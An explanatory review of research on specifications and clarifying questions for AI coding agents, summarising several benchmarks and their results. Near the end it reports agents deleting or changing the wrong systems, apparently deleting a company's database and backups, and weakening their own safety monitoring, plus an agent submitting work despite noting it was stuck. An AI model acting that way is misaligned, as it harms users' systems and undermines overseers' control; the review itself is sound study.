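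Outdated specifications make it hard to tell a bug from intended behavior. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the specification requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or the developers may have changed their minds and updated only the code. A check can detect the mismatch but can't determine whether the specification or the code is wrong.

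Most users of the tools also read only part of the specifications or had another agent review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and they will still agree with one another. A person can still catch it by reading the specification.

Writing a specification may help mainly because it makes developers work out what they want. Several practitioners said that reading the agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided. If that is the main benefit, any planning step should help about as much. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to test this. Some agents would receive a specification, some would not be given the one their developer had written, and some would work with no specification having been written.

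Other evidence is thin. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that better specifications were associated with better code on some measures, but its results for bugs and security flaws were mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes an uncontrolled four-month trial of Spec Kit in three web development teams.

### Is a detailed specification just code?

If a specification has to settle every detail, writing it may be as much work as writing the program. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes this objection in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for coordinating agents, which comes with a specification meant for any coding agent to implement. Much of the specification is effectively code, since it lists database fields, gives exact formulas for delays between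 retries, and includes whole algorithms in pseudocode. Yet when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and could not complete a simple test task.

This was one attempt in March 2026, and a newer model might succeed. Gonzalez also notes that the specification is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. That supports the complaint that it leaves too much out, but it also means the specification and the code are very different.

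Gonzalez draws on Edsger Dijkstra's 1970s essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Dijkstra argued that a looser way of communicating with machines can increase the work on both sides, contrary to the assumption that instructions in ordinary language would make programming easier. In his account, mathematics stagnated while mathematicians wrote in words and advanced once they had symbols. Formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude most kinds of nonsense. Ordinary language feels natural, he thought, because it lets people make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". A mild example is "Round prices to whole numbers", which sounds complete but doesn't specify whether to round up or down.

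Dijkstra also guessed that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. People now use such machines to produce working programs every day, so he was too pessimistic about them. His point about precision still holds, because even a capable agent has to choose a meaning when it receives an ambiguous sentence. But that point applies only to specifications in prose, and Lahiri proposes formal notation, much as Dijkstra recommended.

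Gonzalez's objection applies to formal specifications too, if they are as long as the code. The essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* answers that a specification describes a *set* of acceptable programs, while code is one program from that set. The sorting example supports this. Its complete postcondition fits on one line and does not specify how to sort, so many algorithms of very different length and speed satisfy it.

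How much shorter a specification can be than its program depends on how much of the program the user cares about. For some tasks, unlike sorting, the specification can be nearly as long as the program. If a shop has 40 discounts for 40 kinds of customer, the specification has to list all 40, and the program may do little more. When Endres and colleagues showed models the reference solution, the models' postconditions rejected slightly more wrong programs, apparently because more of the postconditions simply reimplemented the function.

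An incomplete specification can also be useful. In TiCoder's user study, two approved tests were enough to double the share of correct judgements, though two tests are far from a full specification of a program. Specifications that a computer can run also save work later. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that a person who gives an agent a vague request has to judge every result, whereas a test repeats the same check with little effort. The essay recommends detailed, executable specifications for predictable work such as moving data between systems, and only broad limits for exploratory work. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits Lahiri's idea of putting effort into precision where errors would be serious.

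*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* calls a specification sufficient if the user would be happy with any reasonable program that meets it. In one example, a businessperson asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. An agent could reasonably produce a command-line script, a phone app or a web page, and multiply by 1.6 or by 1.609. The one-line request is sufficient if the businessperson does not care about these choices, but they may not discover that they care until they see the wrong tool.

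## Do agents know when to ask the developer a question?

An agent that cannot tell which kind of distance converter the businessperson wants can ask the user a *clarification question*, which seeks information needed for the task. Popular agents can already do this. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and that Codex and the code editor Cursor have interactive modes. But every question takes the developer's time, so an agent also has to judge whether asking is worth it.

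### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the inconvenience of asking. If a wrong guess would waste an hour of the developer's time and answering a question takes five minutes, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is greater than one in twelve.

| Agent's confidence in its guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
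|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 95% | 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Guess |

If a question takes five minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, asking and guessing lose the same amount of time on average when the chance of error is 5/60, or about 8%. If the mistake would waste ten hours, the agent should ask even when it is 99% sure, because a 1% chance of wasting 600 minutes loses six minutes on average, which is more than the question takes.

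Several small doubts can also justify a question that none of them would justify alone. Suppose a request has four gaps, the agent is 95% sure of its guess about each, and each wrong guess would waste an hour. Guessing would waste an average of three minutes per gap, or 12 minutes in total. If the agent can ask all four questions in one message that takes the developer five minutes to answer, it should ask.

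To use this rule, an agent has to estimate its own chance of error. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple method in which the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. But a single threshold for all tasks doesn't account for some mistakes being far more serious than others. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues instead estimate the expected value of each question, which helps the agent choose what to ask and when to stop.

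Agents do not seem to adjust much for how damaging a mistake would be. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a test of five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on incomplete instructions for deploying and running software, where an agent that guesses wrongly may change or delete the wrong system. The test had 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents, and varied how clearly the instruction identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear instructions about the target led to most of the actions on the wrong target. Signs that a mistake would be very damaging had only a weak effect, although by the rule above they should have made the agents much more cautious.

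### Ambig-SWE: what answers are worth

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much agents gain from asking. They took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each one. Agents then worked in three conditions:

- In the *full-information condition*, the agent received the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
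- In the hidden condition, it received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- In the interaction condition, it received the summary and could question a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the developer. GPT-4o played this part. It had the complete issue, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change, and its instructions were to say it didn't know anything else.

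Every model resolved significantly more issues when it could ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over the hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own full-information score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The prompt told the agent that the user had hidden details and instructed it to ask for them, so these results do not show that agents know when to ask. Without that instruction, the models almost never asked. Even with it, Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions, so the researchers added a stage in which the model could write only questions.

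A second experiment tested whether agents could tell when to ask. Each agent received either the complete issue or the summary, at random, and could ask questions before starting work. Asking was correct only when the agent had the summary, so an agent that always asked or never asked would score 50%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees.

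| Model | Accuracy with a neutral prompt | With moderate encouragement | With strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder and Llama 3.1 got similar scores for opposite reasons. Qwen never asked, while Llama asked about more than 90% of both the summaries and the complete issues when the prompt strongly encouraged questions. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked needlessly about only 3% of complete issues but failed to ask about 18% of the summaries.

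The missing information should have been easy to notice, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that their summaries included code, error messages and other concrete details less often than real underspecified issues do. But they counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have scored badly. The models are also old, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025.

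Some of the information the agents got by asking was not about intent, such as which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of issues when it had asked for this and 38% when it hadn't. But it asked for this on only 9% of issues, so file names cannot explain most of its gain from asking questions. The difference was smaller for the newer Claude Sonnet 4, at 67% against 61%.

Models that asked more questions did not necessarily ask better ones. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, yet they gathered about the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about implementation details that the user didn't know.

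### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

The agents in *Ambig-SWE* could see from the start that the summary was vague. In HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues published in April 2026, most gaps become apparent only as the agent works. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five planted gaps, and the agent must resolve all of them to succeed. To check that agents needed to explore, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the database tasks without access to the databases. It asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% with access.

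The prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available to help. In fact, a language model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. The agent receives the stored answer if its question targets a gap, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two others:

- Precision = questions that target a gap ÷ all questions asked
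- Recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5 = 80%, but its precision is 4/50 = 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88 = 14.5%, whereas a plain average of precision and recall would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%. An agent that resolved one gap with one question and guessed at the other four would score 33%.

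Ask-F1 is cruder than the ask-or-guess rule because it treats every gap as equally serious. It also credits a question that covers two gaps with resolving only one. The benchmark excludes gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed operation three times, so a guess is almost always wrong. As a result, it does not test whether an agent can tell a safe guess from a risky one.

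The table gives the April results. Success means that at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
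| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |

These drops are large, but the scoring exaggerates how poorly the agents asked questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If each task had four gaps and the model had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. Its actual success rate was close to that, at 39%. An agent can therefore ask about most of what is missing and still fail most of the tasks. In everyday work, some of those gaps would matter less, and a developer could correct one wrong detail without rejecting the whole result.

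The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. On some database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. None of the four models resolved more than 36% of the gaps in software, a smaller share than the best model resolved in databases. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a familiar one instead of identifying it.

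### Scores by December 2026

The April results no longer describe the best models. As of 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Grok 4.7 at 76.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%.

The leaderboard does not label its scores. Trinh and colleagues use both Ask-F1 and the success rate over three attempts, and the scores are almost certainly success rates. GPT-5.4 scores 9.7% on the leaderboard, which is close to its 9% success rate across all 300 tasks in the original results and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. GPT-5.3-Codex and MiniMax M2.5 fit the same pattern.

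A success rate near 80% is a large change. The designers chose tasks that top models solved about 85% of the time with full information, so the leading models now do almost as well by asking as earlier ones did when given that information. The size of the improvement is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but scored 24% in the original results, and the difference is unexplained. Two hundred of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained models on them or on similar ones. Nearly all the scores come from a single harness, SWE-agent, and *AM-Bench* (2026) found that changing the harness can alter a model's performance on underspecified tasks.

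An agent that codes well may not be good at asking questions. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which does not test asking, but only 57% of those in HiL-Bench, which does. The two scores come from different harnesses, and half of HiL-Bench is database work, but the gap is probably too large for these differences alone to explain.

### Training and designing agents to ask

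One approach is to reward good questions during training. Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a numerical reward for what it does. Each question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned points equal to the fraction of gaps it had asked about. For example, if a task had four gaps and the model asked five questions, three about different gaps and two that were irrelevant or repeated, it would earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45 points.

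With these numbers, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, even without the final bonus, because the reward for one success offsets the penalty for three misses. A developer who strongly dislikes interruptions would want a larger penalty for misses.

The model trained on 120 tasks of one kind, either software or database, and then attempted 30 new ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks. It also improved on the kind it had not trained on, though by less. Thirty tasks is a small sample, but this transfer suggests the model learned more than which details database requests tend to omit.

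HiL-Bench's reward treats all gaps alike. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first tried to find out which missing information does the most harm. They removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues and ran an agent on 700 of the resulting versions, and its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages and other details of the failure had the strongest association with the agent's results, followed by missing guidance on how to make the change. A missing description of the expected behaviour had a much weaker association than either, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

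That order casts some doubt on the idea that agents mainly need to know what the user wants. An error message often shows where the fault is, so supplying it helps the agent diagnose the problem as much as understand the user's intent. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Seed OSS 36B, and a stronger one might have reproduced the error without being given the message.

The researchers also looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer. For example, "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be useful, but few users could answer it. They then trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to ask questions before the coding agent started. The training rewarded questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not redundant. With CLARITI's questions, the agent resolved 36.8% of the issues,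 about the same as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

Other methods change the harness rather than the model. *Ask or Assume* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, uses separate agents to notice missing information and to write code. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with vague instructions, this system resolved 69.4% of issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and came close to the result for agents with complete instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. In *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, Vaughan (2026) relates these findings to existing Codex settings, such as plan mode and instructions in `AGENTS.md`.

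This method still relies on a model to recognize when it should ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), such methods often miss necessary questions. CONTRA instead generates a broad set of possible questions, then filters for those whose answers would change how the program behaves. TiCoder applies a similar test by asking only about cases where its candidate programs give different results. In an experiment with a limit of five questions, CONTRA balanced precision and recall better than both *Ask or Assume* and a direct prompt on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

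### Early and late questions

An agent that asks immediately may ask about something it could have found in the code, but if it waits, it may build a lot of work on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much waiting hurts by controlling when the answer arrived. The study used 84 underspecified tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection built by removing information from existing benchmarks, and ran them more than 6,000 times in total.

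The agents in this experiment could not ask questions. Instead, the harness inserted the missing information at a chosen point as a message from the user, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned" followed by the detail. Gulati and colleagues set each point as a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full information. The missing detail could be the goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule or limit) or an input (which data to use). The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on code tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and on tasks that require calling a series of online tools.

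| When the information arrived | Code: goal | Code: constraint | Code: input | Online tools: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 83% | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| After 10% of the actions | 86% | 81% | 100% | 78% |
| After 30% | 81% | 74% | 92% | 50% |
| After 50% | 67% | 74% | 79% | 44% |
| After 70% | 81% | 74% | 79% | 39% |
| After 90% | 71% | 68% | 75% | 39% |
| Never | 46% | 56% | 63% | 40% |

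On the code tasks, the missing detail helped even when it came after 90% of the actions, which contradicts the claim in the study's summary that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. A likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code, while a short series of tool calls leaves little room to recover from a wrong start. The code figures come from only 18 tasks and three models, so the variation within each column may be due to chance.

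Late answers still led to more wasted work on code tasks. The agent took 10.4 actions that it would not have taken with full information, compared with 0.7 when the answer came early.

An agent working on code can therefore usually wait to ask until it has read the relevant files. On HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps when it could not look at the database, which also suggests that reading should come first. Reading also makes a wrong guess less likely, and the harm from a wrong guess starts to grow mainly when the agent builds on it.

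Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, but the models differ in many other ways.

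### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code in ordinary work. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on simple ones.

Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, another summary of the study, reports that 35% of Claude's pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. Offering a choice can also reveal what the user wants, so about half of the pauses may have concerned intent if those are counted with the clarifications.

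The most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context, some of which Claude could presumably have asked for. This suggests that Claude did not ask often enough. But these figures do not show how many of its questions were necessary, or how often it guessed wrongly and nobody noticed. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

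Users who do not watch every step depend more on the agent to speak up. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code tend to approve each action, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

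### When the user does not know the answer

The simulated users in these experiments are unusually helpful. They reply at once, do not tire of questions and give correct answers. In HiL-Bench, every planted gap has one right answer, which the simulated user always knows. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* could say it did not know, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may still have been more cooperative than a real person.

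Questions are less valuable when the developer's answers are less reliable. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its guess and will follow whatever the developer says. If the developer is right 95% of the time, asking raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. If a mistake wastes an hour, a five-minute question then avoids an average of 15 minutes of lost work. If the developer is right only 75% of the time, the question avoids an average of three minutes, which is less than it takes to ask, so the agent should guess.

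Real users do make such mistakes. In the TiCoder study, programmers were better at recognising a correct result than at supplying one, so an agent may get better answers by proposing a specific result than by asking an open question. The experiments also leave out the time spent waiting for an answer. If the developer has gone home, a question that takes five minutes to answer can delay the work until morning.

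*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses a somewhat less helpful simulated user, which follows a script but sometimes gives only part of an answer or adds a new ambiguity. On short programming problems, GPT-5-Coder still recovered 95% of the missing requirements. It took an average of 1.5 turns to obtain each one, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Models that asked good opening questions were not reliably good at following up, which an experiment with perfect answers would be unlikely to reveal. But the script still contains the right answers, so an agent that keeps asking can get them.

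In an open-source project, the person who answers an agent's questions may not have the authority to decide how the code should behave. The user who reported the Requests bug was not sure which of two programs was at fault. A simulated user like the one in *Ambig-SWE* could have settled this because it would have had the list of files that the developers changed, but the real reporter would have had to ask the maintainers.

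## What do agents do about requirements nobody stated?

An agent can only ask about a gap in its instructions if it notices the gap. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to email every customer whose order is late. If the owner forgets to say where the order records are, the agent has to search for them or ask. But if the owner forgets to say that the agent must not open the file of card details, the agent can send every email without learning about that rule.

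### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, compares these kinds of gap using 48 tasks adapted from two existing benchmarks. Only seven are software repairs, and the others include writing sales reports, scheduling meetings and setting up servers. For each task, the designers wrote one complete request and six defective ones. Each defective request omits or blurs the goal, the constraints (such as a ban on opening certain data) or the context needed to produce the result (such as which of several data sources to use).

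Five models each ran in four harnesses, making 20 pairings. Each pairing attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs (48 × 7 × 20 × 3). A run counted as successful if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full request, including any left out of the version it received.

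| Request | Complete | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, but they stayed within the rules. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full information, but broke a rule in every one of them. A user who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed the violations.

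Unclear context mainly increased token use. Agents averaged 181,000 tokens when the context was ambiguous and 107,000 when they had full information, probably in part because ambiguity meant they had to find and compare several possible sources.

GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when requests were complete, but the lowest average success rates across the six defective versions.

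### How much could questions recover?

The agents in this experiment could ask questions, but nobody answered them. The designers instead estimated what answers would have been worth. If an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. All other runs kept their original results. The estimated gain is therefore:

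share of runs with a question × (success with full information − observed success, for those runs)

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Full information would have raised success in those runs by about 76 percentage points, for an estimated overall gain of 24 points. When the constraints were missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. Full information would have raised success in those runs from zero to 64.8%, for an estimated overall gain of 3.2 points (0.049 × 64.8).

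The second figure is low because agents rarely asked, even though the answers would have been nearly as useful. If an agent had asked in every run, its estimated success rate under this method would be the full-information rate of 76.5%.

The estimate overstates how much the agents' questions would have helped, because it assumes that any question would have gotten the agent all the missing information, including rules it had not asked about. It also ignores rules that the agent broke before asking.

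### Is it fair to score agents on rules they never saw?

An agent that stopped to ask for the missing goal got no reply and was counted as failing, even though asking was sensible. The 12.5% success rate for missing goals therefore understates how well agents handle them. HiL-Bench is a better test of this because it supplies answers. The lack of replies matters much less for missing constraints, because agents almost never asked about them.

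The harness also stopped any run that reached 300 seconds. Few runs did, and excluding them raises success with full information only slightly, to 79.2%, and leaves success with missing constraints at zero.

The hidden rules are a more serious problem. In one task, the agent has to find three possible times for a meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the descriptions of the tools that open them warn that these tools expose private data and are not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice breaks the hidden rule, and most human assistants would probably do the same. The designers' instructions for writing the other tasks allowed similar advice. The success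 rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore limits they could have inferred.

The ambiguous version of the same task is only a little fairer. It forbids opening clearly secret material but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the final submission.

When the request stated the rules, agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs. Since agents rarely ask about rules, *AM-Bench* recommends that users who are short on time state the limits first, then the result they want, and then the context.

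### Acting on the wrong object

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests a gap that agents are more likely to notice. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains instructions for routine operations, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or restarting a service. Each instruction has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208. The most precise versions name the exact object to change, while the vaguest use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit.

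The scoring software compares the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent changed the intended object and nothing else. Otherwise, the agent changed the wrong object, acted more broadly than necessary, or did not act.

Of the runs in which agents acted, 55.8–67.8% crossed at least one of these boundaries, depending on the model and harness. The study's summary mistakenly gives this as a share of all runs. The correct range for all runs is lower, at 27.0–46.3%, because agents often stopped without changing anything.

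When agents acted, 67.9% of runs on the most precise versions were safe successes, compared with 8.6% on the vaguest. The share of runs that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. In the logs, agents chose a plausible object from what they found nearby and acted on it without checking. Agents infer intent from a codebase in much the same way, but here the surroundings did not contain enough evidence to identify the right object.

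Even with the most precisely identified objects, agents acted too broadly in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, so vague instructions don't fully explain the problem. Some of those actions may have been defensible, because the scoring counts only one action per task as safe.

Agents asked more questions when a command's object was vaguer, but not when the command could do more damage. A vague object gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which branch to delete, while a dangerous command with a clear object does not. *AM-Bench* similarly found that agents asked many questions about missing goals but few about missing rules.

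The harness affected whether a model that hesitated asked a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. The researchers suspect Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it, though they did not test this.

The models in this study were small or old, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents could run any command without approval. Many developers would require approval for risky operations, so these rates do not predict how often accidents happen at work. But such accidents do happen. In 2026 an agent reportedly deleted PocketOS's real database and its backups while working on a test version of the company's systems, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes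 two cases from October in which OpenAI's agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. In one, the agent did so because an earlier instruction had told it not to send messages while searching Slack.

### The payment that had already gone through

Some unstated requirements can be found in the project itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online checkout that keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the logs show that when a payment times out, the charge has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so paying again could charge the customer twice.

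If the agent adds the module as requested, the shop will charge many of these customers twice. The owner will find out from the duplicate charges and have to ask for a correction, perhaps more than once. An agent that reads the payment records first can see that a customer has already paid and complete the order without a second charge.

Liu and colleagues use this case to separate three sets of requirements:

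- The *stated requirements* are what the request asks for. Here, the agent should try the payment again.
- The *true requirements* are everything the finished work must satisfy. Here, they include charging each order exactly once.
- The *inferred requirements* are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. They start from the request and can change as the agent reads the project and runs experiments.

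An agent follows a request literally if it infers no requirements beyond the stated ones. Liu and colleagues call the opposite *outcome alignment*, the ability to satisfy the true requirements even when the request is incomplete.

Asking a clarifying question might not have helped in this case. The owner does not know about the lost replies, so if the agent asked whether to retry a payment that had timed out, the owner would probably say yes. The agent would have to check the records first and then tell the owner what it found.

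### Testing whether agents find such requirements

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of tasks whose opening requests leave out most of their requirements. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements. The opening request covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

AI agents built TiGanEval's tasks from existing tasks that had complete instructions, and human experts reviewed them. The experts checked that an agent could infer every requirement from the files, records or experiments, and that the evidence supported only one correct behaviour. These checks make TiGanEval a fairer test than the tasks with missing constraints in *AM-Bench*.

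In one task, the owner of a group of online services wants a nightly check for unexpected changes to their settings. The owner states that settings reported in a different order do not count as a change, but does not mention that a problem lasting several nights should stay a single log entry, or that a problem that returns after being fixed should get a new one. The agent can learn both rules by replaying the project's recorded runs. GPT-5.6-Luna's first submission met only the stated requirement. Kimi-K3 found two of the unstated ones in the records and met three of the task's five requirements.

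Each model attempted every task under two main conditions. In the full-information condition, it received all five requirements and could submit once. In the partial condition, it received the incomplete request and could submit up to four times. After each failed submission, a simulated user described a problem, such as a double charge, without stating the rule it violated. In both conditions, the prompt included an instruction to treat the owner's messages as evidence about the project, not as a specification.

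The table shows how often eight strong models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full information | Partial request: first submission | Partial request: by the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
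| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |

On the first submission, the models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower than they did with full information. Chance is unlikely to explain such large drops, because the average share of requirements met varied by only a few points when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with two of the models.

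The models can evidently infer many unstated requirements when the prompt encourages it, but they seldom find all of them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the eight models met 42–69% of individual requirements on their first submission, compared with 84–94% when they had full information. When the prompt told them to do exactly what the request said and infer nothing more, the share met on the first submission was 16 to 34 points lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that outcome alignment is "broadly missing", which is too strong, because an agent fails the task whether it misses one requirement out of five or all five.

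Liu and colleagues did not test any Claude, Gemini or Grok models, although they used Claude Opus 5 to help build the tasks. *AM-Bench* tested only DeepSeek, GPT and GLM models. Neither experiment included the models at the top of the HiL-Bench leaderboard, so the best current agents may do better than those tested.

### What feedback and planning added

Feedback helped much more on software than on research. By its fourth submission, Kimi-K3 had succeeded on 82.5% of the software tasks, compared with 90.0% when it had full information. MiMo-v2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each came within 12.5 points of their full-information results, while the three GPT models remained at least 35 points below their own. On the research tasks, Kimi-K3 reached only 20.8%, compared with 50.0% when it had full information.

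Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of mistake shows up. A violated software requirement often produces a visible error when the agent runs the program. An unsuitable control group in an experiment causes no such error, so the agent has to work out from the records that something is wrong.

After the first submission, most progress depended on the user's reports. The models met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user reported a problem with them. When the user reported a problem, the models fixed between 37.0% and 58.7% of the affected requirements by the next submission. In real use, each report could mean that something had already gone wrong for a customer.

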